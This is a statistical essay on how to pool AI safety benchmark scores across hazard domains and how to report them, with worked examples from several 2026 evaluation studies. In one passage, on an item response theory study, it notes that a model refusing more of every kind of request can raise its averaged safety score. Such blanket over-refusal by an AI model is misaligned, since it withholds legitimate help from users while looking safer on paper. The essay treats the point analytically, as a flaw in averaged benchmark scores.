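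Averaged over the 20 models, domain scores were highest for misinformation (95.7%) and malicious use (91.8%), and lowest for privacy and impersonation (24.3%) and unqualified professional advice (53.8%). Each model's overall score is the equal-weight mean of its ten domain scores. Because the domains have similar numbers of prompts, the item-pooled rate would be almost the same (73.8% against 73.2% over all the models).

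Contreras reports the standard deviation of each model's domain scores, which includes both real differences and sampling error. We can separate the two with the Hedges method. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest mean, 86.2%, and a standard deviation of 21.1 points, or a variance of 445 squared points. We can calculate the average of $y_i(1-y_i)$ from the mean and variance alone, and with about 23 prompts per domain, this gives an average sampling variance of about 35 squared points. By our calculation, subtracting the sampling variance leaves a $\tau^2$ of 410 and a $\tau$ of about 20 points. The same calculation gives a $\tau$ between 16.5 and 33 points for the other 19 models.

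The uncertainty in the 86.2% therefore depends heavily on the estimand. The standard error is about 1.9 points (interval 82.5% to 89.9%) for these ten domains alone, but 6.7 points (interval 71.1% to 101.3%) for the mean of a wider population of similar domains. Five other models have means within about three points of Claude Haiku 3.5, so even the narrower interval gives little basis for ranking these models.

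Raw inverse-variance weights would fail on this data set because 12 of the 20 models scored 100% in at least one domain, which gives a sampling variance of zero. Claude Haiku 3.5's median domain score was 97.8%. With at most 25 prompts per domain, the two middle scores must have been 95.7% and 100%, so the model had perfect scores in exactly five domains. With zero variances, those five domains would share all the weight, and the model would get an overall score of 100% with no uncertainty, although it responded unsafely to 12 of 22 privacy prompts. Adding 0.5 to both the safe and unsafe response counts in each domain avoids infinite weights, but a perfect domain with 22 prompts would still get about 12 times the weight of privacy.

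### Effects that differ between tasks

Agrawal and Mamidi formally pooled their results. They tested Jev and two other automated judges, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, on three tasks (humour, helpfulness and summaries), with 1,500 pairs of texts in each. To separate the effect of a text's label from the effect of its position, they showed each pair in all four combinations of label and order. They also attached invented claims to the texts, for example that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one of them or that a human had written it, and then swapped the claims.

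For each judge, the paper pools each effect across the three tasks by REML and uses the modified Hartung-Knapp interval. It doesn't report a fixed-effect estimate, but we can reconstruct one by calculating each effect's standard error from the printed intervals. All figures in the table are changes in the probability of choosing a text, in percentage points.

| Effect | Humour, helpfulness, summaries | Fixed-effect (our reconstruction) | Random-effects (reported) |
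|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, label B instead of A | 3.86, −1.59, −0.54 | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) | 0.57 (−6.60 to 7.75) |
| Jev, first position | −2.25, −2.27, −6.11 | −3.2 (−3.6 to −2.8) | −3.53 (−9.03 to 1.97) |
| Jev, readers' endorsement | 13.55, 13.71, 12.71 | 13.4 (13.1 to 13.7) | 13.35 (12.04 to 14.65) |
| Clef Flash, "human-written" instead of "AI-written" | 3.57, −0.24, 32.15 | 1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) | 11.82 (−32.15 to 55.79) |

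The two methods give almost the same estimate for Jev's label bias but support different conclusions. The fixed-effect result suggests that Jev has a small, very well established preference for the label B, but none of the three task effects is inside the fixed-effect interval, and two of them are negative. The random-effects result suggests that the average effect across similar tasks could be zero or several points in either direction, which is a fair account of what three tasks can show about a wider population.

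Agrawal and Mamidi write that their pooling summarises the three tasks in the study. The random-effects interval is much too wide for that purpose, because most of its width comes from uncertainty about other tasks. The equal-weight mean of the three label effects is 0.58 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 0.7. But it isn't clear who would need that average, since anyone using Jev to judge humour should expect a bias of almost four points.

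Jev favoured the second text in all three tasks, and each effect is significant by itself, but the pooled interval includes zero. With three tasks the Student $t$ multiplier is 4.30, so one effect much larger than the other two is enough to make the average uncertain. The non-significant pooled result is therefore not evidence that Jev has no position bias.

The reader-endorsement effect has a $\tau$ of 0.4 points, small compared with its average of 13.35, and the by-task, fixed-effect and random-effects analyses all support the same conclusion. It was the only one of the study's 45 pooled effects to remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

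Fixed-effect and random-effects estimates differ most for Clef Flash's response to claims of human authorship. The effect was 32 points for summaries and nearly zero for helpfulness. Because the helpfulness effect has the smallest sampling variance, it gets 78% of the fixed-effect weight, while summaries get less than 4%. The fixed-effect estimate of 1.6 points would lead a reader to dismiss a bias that changed the judge's choice on 39.5% of pairs in one task.

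$I^2$ was above 90% in 41 of the 45 pools, mostly because each task has 1,500 pairs or texts, which makes each effect estimate very precise. One pool measures how much Perplexity Decider's ratings change when a text has the identifier 2 instead of 1. Its $I^2$ is 94.6%, but its $\tau$ is only 0.1 points. For Jev's label bias, $I^2$ is only slightly higher, at 99.9%, but $\tau$ is 2.9 points.

### Clinical questions with no between-question term

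In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) used fixed-effect weights on results that clearly differ. Four open-source language models wrote treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, then rated the recommendations from 0 to 100 on seven questions, such as dose adjustment and adverse effects. In half the ratings, the rater had a rubric listing what a good answer for that patient should contain, and in the rest it had none.

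Baek and colleagues mainly studied how the rubric changed the ratings, but they also compared recommendations written with and without reference documents. They estimated the difference between these two groups for each of the seven questions and averaged the estimates by inverse variance. They report a pooled effect of 13.60 points, with an interval of 13.50 to 13.71. Their formula includes no between-question variance, and they state that it assumes the estimates are independent.

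We can check the common-effect assumption using the paper's table of mean scores. Without a rubric, the differences for the seven questions were 11.6, 10.3, 14.1, 15.1, 14.2, 12.7 and 16.9 points. Their standard errors, approximated from the reported residual variances, are between 0.12 and 0.16 points. Inverse-variance weighting with these standard errors reproduces the pooled estimate almost exactly and gives a $Q$ of about 1,300, whereas sampling error alone would give 6 on average. The assumption is therefore untenable, and $\tau$ is about 2.2 points.

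A random-effects analysis gives a mean of 13.5 points and a Hartung-Knapp interval of 11.5 to 15.6. This interval is about 20 times as wide as the published one, but the practical conclusion hardly changes, because the reference documents raised the score on every question by at least ten points. The published interval is defensible for a weighted average of these seven questions, but it does not reliably predict the effect on an eighth.

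The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a rater scored all seven questions in the same session. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the pooled effect would rise by a factor of about 2.8, and its standard error would rise from 0.05 to 0.09 points. That is still far below the random-effects standard error of 0.83, so leaving out the between-question variance is the more serious problem. The regressions also let average scores differ between patients but assume that reference documents have the same benefit for every patient, so the standard errors largely leave out the uncertainty from having only 16 patients.

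The pooled 13.60 measures the advantage of recommendations written with documents only when the rater has no rubric. Baek and colleagues describe it as the average advantage, but their regression uses rating without a rubric as its baseline and adds separate terms for rating with one. With a rubric, the differences ranged from 20.5 to 72.2 points and averaged 47.8. Another pooled coefficient, 12.97, is the number of points by which the model Gemma-4 rated higher than Qwen-3.5, but with a rubric Gemma-4's scores were about two points lower.

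Averaging can also hide differences altogether. The pooled difference between recommendations by the models Nemotron and Qwen-3.5 was 0.01 points, with an interval of −0.14 to 0.15. Baek and colleagues also combined the seven p-values by Fisher's method, which tests whether there is a difference on any question, and the combined p-value was below 0.001. The two models differed on some questions, but those differences cancelled out in the average.

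### Partial pooling of five laboratory tasks

In the last of the four studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) pooled because few participants succeeded. They ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use leading language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement.

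The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks, from cell culture to virus production. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, and estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

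Hong and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical logistic regression to all five tasks. The model partially pools the effect of language models across tasks. It also gives each participant their own skill level, because the same people attempted all the tasks and their results on different tasks are not independent. They compared this model with three others by cross-validation, which measures how well each one predicts results left out of the fitting, and chose the best.

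For the three core tasks, the Bayesian model estimates a ratio of 1.32 in favour of language models, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio for the same outcome was below 1. The model's estimate is above 1 because it uses information from individual tasks, and success rates were higher with language models in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, the success rate was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without.

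This use of partial pooling is easier to defend than a pooled score that replaces the separate results. Hong and colleagues labelled the analysis post hoc and reported it alongside the planned outcome and the results for every task. They found that the four candidate models gave broadly similar pooled effects but differed on individual tasks.

Their prediction for a new, "typical" task, a ratio of 1.42 with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, is weaker evidence. They write that this probably rules out larger effects, but five tasks provide little information about how much such effects vary, so the upper limit depends partly on the prior. The tasks were also not interchangeable, since participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Someone trying to make a virus has to complete every necessary step. The average benefit per task could be modest even if the benefit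 on the hardest task were large, and the benefit on the hardest task might matter more.

### Pooling differences instead of levels

The three studies with formal pooling all pool differences between conditions, whereas Contreras averages score levels. Differences are often easier to defend because a score level depends on how hard the evaluator made the test. For most domains, Contreras gave the software only the policy and a general description of the system. For hate speech, copyright and sexually explicit content, Contreras also supplied example prompts, and for sexually explicit content it added detailed instructions to make the prompts more adversarial. Scores in those three domains would probably have been higher without these additions. But all 20 models received the same prompts, so a harder set lowers the scores of both models being compared, and much of its effect cancels in the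 difference.

How much cancels depends on whether the two systems find the same domains hard. Suppose the true scores of systems A and B both have variance $\tau^2$ across domains, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The variance of the true differences is then

$$\text{Var}(\theta_{A,i} - \theta_{B,i}) = 2\tau^2(1-\rho)$$

The between-domain variance of the differences is smaller than $\tau^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.8, $\tau$ for the differences is 63% of $\tau$ for the levels. If $\rho$ is zero, it is 41% larger than $\tau$ for the levels.

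We estimate from Contreras's published means and standard deviations that the correlation was between 0.7 and 0.8 for a typical pair of models, depending on how much sampling error the models shared by answering the same prompts. The typical $\tau$ was about 24 points for levels and between 15 and 18 points for differences. Differences vary less than levels, but still enough that if $\tau$ is 15, a model that is better than another by 10 points on average will be worse in about a quarter of similar domains.

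Contreras's own comparison of models did not pair scores by domain. An analysis of variance on the 20 models gave a p-value of 0.04, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, which Contreras attributes to having only ten domain scores per model. The analysis treated each model's scores as unrelated to the other models' scores, so privacy being hard for all models counted as noise. Subtracting each domain's average first reduces the residual standard deviation from 25.2 to 12.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two models' means then falls from 11.3 to 5.8 points, and the smallest difference that passes the correction falls from about 41 to about 21 points. The best and worst models differed by 33.8 points, which would then be significant on the existing data.

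The next table compares heterogeneity across the studies. The values of $\tau$ for Agrawal and Mamidi are square roots of the $\tau^2$ they report, and we calculated the others from published means and standard deviations.

| Study | Quantity | Domains or tasks | Mean (points) | $\tau$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Claude Haiku 3.5's safety score | 10 | 86.2 | 20 |
| Contreras | Difference between two typical models | 10 | varies by pair | 15 to 18 |
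| Agrawal and Mamidi | Endorsement effect, Jev | 3 | 13.35 | 0.4 |
| Agrawal and Mamidi | Label effect, Jev | 3 | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| Agrawal and Mamidi | Human-authorship effect, Clef Flash | 3 | 11.82 | 17.7 |
| Baek and colleagues | Benefit of documents, no rubric | 7 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Baek and colleagues | Benefit of documents, with rubric | 7 | 47.8 | 18 |

The estimates from three tasks are very rough, and the scales are not strictly comparable because a point can mean a share of safe responses, a choice probability or a rating. Still, differences between conditions can vary as much as safety scores do, so each comparison needs its own homogeneity check.

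### Where differences also fail

Taking differences doesn't help with the clinical ratings that used a rubric. Across the seven questions, scores had a standard deviation of 18.4 points without reference documents and 11.4 points with them, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.3. The differences between the two sets had a standard deviation of 18.3 points, about the same as the scores without documents. Documents helped most on questions where the models had scored close to zero without them, and least on the comorbidity question, where the models had already averaged 56.

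Ratings without a rubric looked far more consistent, with average scores between 74 and 78 on all seven questions. But on cost-effectiveness, recommendations written without documents averaged 68 when the rater had no rubric and 7 when it had one. Agreement across questions was a bad sign here, because a low $\tau$ can mean that the rater is insensitive to differences in quality.

Judge error cancels out of the difference between two systems only if the judge treats both alike. If the judge adds three points to every score in a domain, the difference is unaffected. If it misses one unsafe response in five, as in the earlier example, every difference shrinks by a fifth. If it favours one system's style, the difference includes that bias. The raters in Baek and colleagues' study scored Gemma-4's recommendations above Qwen-3.5's on all seven questions without a rubric, but below them on all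 seven with one. Pooling either set of differences would have produced a precise and consistent result, but the two results would have had opposite signs.

Perfect scores can also distort the pooled difference. Twelve of Contreras's models scored 100% on misinformation. For any two of them, the observed difference in that domain and its estimated variance are both zero, so the inverse-variance weight is infinite. The pooled difference would then be exactly zero, no matter how much the models differed on privacy.

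Finally, effects that are constant on one scale can vary widely on another. Suppose a new filter halves system X's unsafe responses in every domain.

| Domain | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Malicious use | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Hate speech | 8% | 4% | 4 |
| Self-harm | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5 |
| Professional advice | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Privacy | 60% | 30% | 30 |

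The filter halves the rate of unsafe responses in every domain, so the ratios show no heterogeneity. In percentage points, the gains range from 1 to 30. Their equal-weight mean is 10 points, but if the evaluator ran two independent tests of the original size, the fixed-effect estimate would be 2.3 points, because the smallest gains are also the most precise. Pooling ratios avoids this problem and suits a claim about the filter. The pooled ratio can't be used to judge whether system X is safe enough to use, since a system that still fails on 30% of privacy prompts would get the same ratio as one that had gone from 2% to 1%.

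## Weights set by purpose, and reporting domains separately

Fixed-effect and random-effects pooling both take their weights from the test results. An evaluator can instead decide before the test what the overall figure is for, and fix the weights to suit that purpose. If $a_i$ is the weight on domain $i$ and the weights add up to one, the *stratified estimate* and its variance are

$$\hat\mu_a = \sum a_i y_i, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu_a) = \sum a_i^2 v_i$$

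Survey statisticians use these formulas when they sample separately from several groups, called *strata*, whose shares of the population they know. The variance formula assumes that errors in different domains are independent, but not that the domains share one true score.

With equal weights, every $a_i$ for system X is 1/6. The six sampling variances add up to 55.4, and dividing by 36 gives 1.54, so the standard error is 1.24 points. The estimate is 80.0%, with a 95% interval of 77.6% to 82.4%.

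Adding prompts now makes the estimate more precise without changing what it measures. The 900 extra privacy prompts from the earlier example, which moved the item-pooled rate by almost 18 points, leave the stratified estimate at 80.0% and reduce its standard error to 0.97 points. An evaluator can also use the weights to decide how many prompts to give each domain. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when the number of prompts in each domain is proportional to $a_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the domain's true score. For system X's 1,600 prompts, that means about 116 on misinformation and 405 on privacy, which would reduce the standard error to 0.81 points. The evaluator needs only rough guesses at the scores, from a pilot or an earlier system, and a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

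### Use and severity

Equal weights are the usual default, but they treat a failure on misinformation as exactly as important as one on privacy. If the figure is meant to describe a particular deployment, the weights should be the shares of requests that users are expected to send in each domain. And if some failures do more harm than others, the weights can include severity. Let $u_i$ be domain $i$'s share of use, $h_i$ the harm from one unsafe response and $\theta_i$ the true score. The expected harm per request is

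$$\sum u_i h_i (1-\theta_i)$$

A stratified estimate with weights proportional to $u_i h_i$ ranks systems in the same order as this sum.

The table shows results for system X under four sets of weights. The second row is for a hypothetical workplace assistant that gets 40% of its requests on professional advice, 25% on privacy, 20% on misinformation and 5% in each of the other domains.

| Weights | Estimate for system X | Standard error |
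|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80.0% | 1.2 |
| Expected use in a workplace assistant | 71.2% | 2.2 |
| Equal use, self-harm failures ten times as harmful | 83.0% | 1.7 |
| Equal use, privacy failures ten times as harmful | 56.0% | 3.3 |

Putting extra weight on self-harm raises system X's score, even though it sounds strict, because the system does better on self-harm than it does on average. A developer who could choose the weights after seeing the results could vary the score within a 27-point range in this table alone. The evaluator should therefore publish the weights before the test.

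Finding defensible severities is harder than doing the arithmetic. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recommend the engineering definition of risk as severity times likelihood. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Many use ordinal scales, such as 1 to 5, without saying whether the steps are equal. An evaluator who uses such ratings as weights assumes that one failure at level 5 is as bad as five failures at level 1, which few raters would have intended.

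Likelihood is easier to estimate if the developer shares usage data. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is, and found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk.

### These six domains or a wider population

The standard error of 1.24 points applies to these six domains, while the random-effects standard error of 9.0 points (with the Hedges $\tau^2$) applies to a wider population of domains. If a regulator has named the six hazards, the smaller standard error is the right one.

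An evaluator can also combine the two views, as Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) did in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* for MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They treated its four broad domains (STEM, humanities, social science and other) as fixed strata, partly because four are too few to estimate how much domains vary. Within each domain, they treated the subjects as draws from a wider population. Their formula works with any fixed weights, including equal weights for subjects and weights proportional to the number of questions.

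The language model Qwen3 8B averaged 76.4% over the subjects. Treating all its answers as independent gives a margin of ±0.7 points, and allowing for variation between subjects gives ±4.7. Across the six models tested, the first margin ranged from 0.7 to 0.8 points and the second from 3.3 to 5.3. Some of that increase comes from the method's deliberately conservative bounds. An ordinary 95% interval based on the published spread between subjects would be about ±3.2 points for Qwen3 8B, still more than four times the first margin.

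Lin, Frei and de la Peña also consider an evaluator who only wants the score on the full, fixed set of questions but can't run them all. For that score, the variation between subjects cancels out, and a random sample of 5,000 questions estimates it to within 1.54 points with at least 95% probability.

The mixed approach seems sensible for safety tests. The hazards are usually a deliberate list, but the scenarios within each hazard are a sample of what users might try. The evaluator would therefore treat the hazards as fixed and the scenarios as random, computing the clustered standard error described earlier separately in each hazard stratum.

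### Strong domains that offset a dangerous one

Any weighted average lets a gain in one domain offset a loss in another. Under equal weights, a 12-point gain on professional advice makes up for a 12-point loss on privacy. System Z scores 96% in five domains and responds unsafely to every privacy prompt, yet its equal-weight mean is 80.0%, the same as system X's. Raising the weight on privacy increases the gain needed elsewhere, but some gain can still offset the loss.

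Several other rules limit the trade or forbid it.

| Rule | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 80.0% | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| Geometric mean | 76.7% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Minimum | 40% | 88% | 0% |
| Domains below 80% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The *geometric mean* multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, so a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. It is lenient toward low scores above zero. If system Z responded safely to one privacy prompt in ten, its geometric mean would be 66%. For system X, the penalty for scoring 40% on privacy and 70% on professional advice is only about three points. The evaluator must also compute the mean from the safe shares. The geometric mean of system X's *unsafe* shares is 11.4%, which would imply a safety score of 88.6%, and a single domain with no failures would reduce that mean to zero.

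The *minimum* does not let a high score in one domain offset a low score in another, but it is biased downward when the scores are noisy. Suppose a system has a true score of 90% in each of six domains and the evaluator uses 100 prompts per domain. Some domains will score below 90% by chance, and the lowest of the six scores will be about 86% on average. With 25 prompts per domain it will be about 82%, and with 20 domains of 100 prompts each, about 84%. A developer who tests more hazards therefore tends to get a lower minimum for the same system, which discourages broader testing.

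The bias hardly matters for system X, whose privacy score is 30 points below its next lowest, or about 4.5 standard errors of the difference. For system Y, sampling error alone could explain all the differences between domains, so its minimum of 88% probably understates its weakest true score.

A *threshold rule* sets a required score for each domain and can be stricter for more dangerous ones. Because scores are noisy, a system that meets the requirement can fail by chance and one that doesn't can pass, so the evaluator has to decide which error to guard against more. Suppose the rule requires an observed score of at least 90% in each of six domains, again with 100 prompts per domain. A system whose true score is 92% in every domain will fail at least one of them about 69% of the time.

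If the evaluator fails a system only when the whole 95% interval lies below 90%, a domain with a true score of 85% would pass more than half the time. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 90% would mean that a system with true scores of 92% passes any given domain only about 9% of the time. This stricter rule suits severe hazards because it makes the developer show that the system is safe, but it is fair only with many more than 100 prompts.

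### How AILuminate grades hazards

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes both an overall grade and separate hazard grades. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 hazards, including indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate, privacy and specialised advice. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, defines the overall score as the number of unsafe responses divided by all responses, which is the item-pooled failure rate. Each hazard score is the same calculation on the prompts for that hazard.

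MLCommons then compares each score with that of a reference system, made from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference score, both overall and for each hazard, is the worse of the two models' scores.

| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
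| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons still describes the same scale on its website, and a draft benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) uses the same grading method.

Pooling the items means that the overall grade counts a response that helps someone build a weapon the same as financial advice without a disclaimer. Good results on most hazards can also hide a poor result on one. Suppose every hazard has the same number of prompts, and the reference system responds unsafely to 2% of the prompts in each. A system that responds unsafely to 0.4% of prompts in 11 hazards and 7.5% in the twelfth would have an overall rate of just under 1%. It would get "Very Good" overall and "Poor" on the twelfth hazard. Readers who open the detailed report would see the "Poor", which is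 a good argument for publishing the hazard grades.

The stated reason for the single grade is that nontechnical users face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. Evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty the paper reports, and one system's error band can span several grades. The evaluator was tuned to miss few unsafe responses, so it wrongly flags many safe ones, although the reference system's score has the same bias.

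Sampling error would also matter for an "Excellent" on a single hazard. The official test has 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard if MLCommons divides them evenly. A system with no unsafe responses to 1,000 independent prompts could still have a true unsafe-response rate of 0.3%, three times the limit. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, warns that good results don't show that a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses.

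### Whether the domains measure one thing

An overall score would be easier to interpret if one underlying trait, "safety", determined how models do in every domain. Researchers test this by comparing many models to see whether those that do well in one domain also do well in the others.

This differs from the common-effect assumption. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower on privacy than on misinformation, the two domains would be perfectly correlated across models, and a single trait could explain the ranking of the models. But no model would have the same true score in both domains.

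The usual tool is *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each prompt as an exam question. In its common two-parameter form,

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } j) = c_j\,(z_m - d_j)$$

where $z_m$ is the model's ability, $d_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $c_j$ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.

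In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to see how many traits would explain those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% with an acceptable fit.

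They call the first factor refusal strictness. It covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with the second factor, truthfulness, but had a correlation of 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

The evidence against a single trait is strong, but it is less certain what the three traits are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three, and that the names only summarise which benchmarks go together. They also list different scoring methods for each factor. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the first, other automated scorers grade the two in the second, and the two in the third are scored by matching strings of text. Some of what looks like separate traits could therefore be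 differences between scoring methods.

They point out that an unweighted average of such benchmarks gives extra weight to any behaviour that several benchmarks measure, and hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Suppose a model starts refusing more requests of every kind. It gains 10 points on each of the three harmful-request benchmarks, loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard, and scores the same on the other four. Its average over the eight benchmarks rises by 2.5 points, although it may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

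*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fitted a model with several abilities to results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. Six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. WMDP, which counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, so weaker models look safer on it. An average that includes both benchmarks therefore rewards reasoning through BBQ and penalises it through WMDP.

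Finding one safety dimension here doesn't contradict the three factors above. Six of the 16 benchmarks test reasoning, so the largest contrast in the data is between reasoning and safety. Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions. The models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

A single benchmark can have the same problem. HELM Safety averages five datasets into one score, and Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the four that concern harmful requests. On three of these, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, so the datasets barely distinguish models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, but a single ability did not explain its results. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out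 responses clearly better than the best single-ability model. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items had little to do with safety. With 81 AI models and 398 items, the exact number of abilities is uncertain.

Stewart and colleagues concede that a composite can still rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. Bread and rent don't measure one underlying quantity, but a consumer price index that combines them has a clear meaning because its weights come from what households buy. A safety average over unrelated domains also gets its meaning from its weights. This is a strong reason to set the weights by purpose, since precision weights are hard to justify when there is no single trait to measure precisely.

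### Many domains and few labels

A disadvantage of reporting domains separately is that each score depends on its own small sample. Government statisticians have the same problem when a national survey includes only a few households from each district. They use *small area estimation*, which improves a district's estimate with information from outside the district.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply these methods to AI tests in three steps. They begin with a cheap prediction for every item, such as an AI judge's label or the share of earlier models that passed it. Suppose a judge labels 50% of responses to 1,000 privacy prompts as safe. On a random 100 of those prompts, the judge says 52% and human graders say 45%. The judge is seven points too generous, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 43%. (The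 full method also estimates how much of the judge's prediction to use.)

The second step shrinks each domain's estimate towards a value predicted for that domain instead of the overall mean. The third lets related domains, such as several task types from one benchmark, share information.

They tested the method on 9,324 questions in 34 task types. They had the evaluated model's answer to every question, so they could check each estimate. Sampling 10% of the questions left about 27 per task type.

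| Estimate | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Sample average in each task type | 8.2 |
| Corrected with the questions' past difficulty | 7.4 |
| Corrected, then shrunk towards a predicted value | 6.1 |
| The same, with information shared between related task types | 5.9 |

The final error is 28% lower, roughly the reduction an evaluator would get by testing twice as many questions. Shrinking towards a common mean, with no outside information, barely reduced the error. Poor predictions could increase it, and it rose to 10.5 points when Kawano and colleagues used the answers of one small earlier model as the predictions, at full strength.

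These were tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, and a second study used satisfaction ratings, so the gain may be a different size for safety scores. Shrinkage also has a risk specific to safety. If earlier systems handled privacy well and a new one doesn't, shrinking the new system's score toward a prediction based on the earlier systems raises it. This is another reason to publish raw scores beside shrunken ones.

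All of this requires a random sample. In the satisfaction data, Kawano and colleagues sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, as might happen when reviewers mostly read flagged conversations. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A developer who estimates safety from user complaints would have the same problem.

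### Publishing one number

There are still good reasons to publish an overall figure. A buyer has to choose one system, and a developer tracking 20 versions of a model needs a single number to plot. If the evaluator gives only domain scores, somebody else will probably average them, perhaps with weights that nobody chose deliberately. Averages also predict some things well. Ai2 found that a benchmark's plain average ranked models by their performance on randomly held-out questions slightly better than Ai2's own method did.

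The pooled score should be reported with enough detail to show readers what it leaves out. For system X, the evaluator could report 80.0% (77.6% to 82.4%), name the six domains, and state that it chose equal weights before the test. The same line should give the lowest domain score, 40% (30.4% to 49.6%) for privacy, and any thresholds the system missed. A table should list every domain's score, interval and number of prompts, so that readers with other priorities can apply their own weights.

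An evaluator who uses the pooled figure to rank two systems should also say which weights would reverse the ranking. System X beats system Y by four points on misinformation and two on malicious use, but loses by 48 on privacy. X can come out ahead only if privacy gets less than 7.7% of the weight, even if misinformation gets all the rest. A reader who thinks privacy deserves at least that much can prefer Y on these scores without choosing the other weights.
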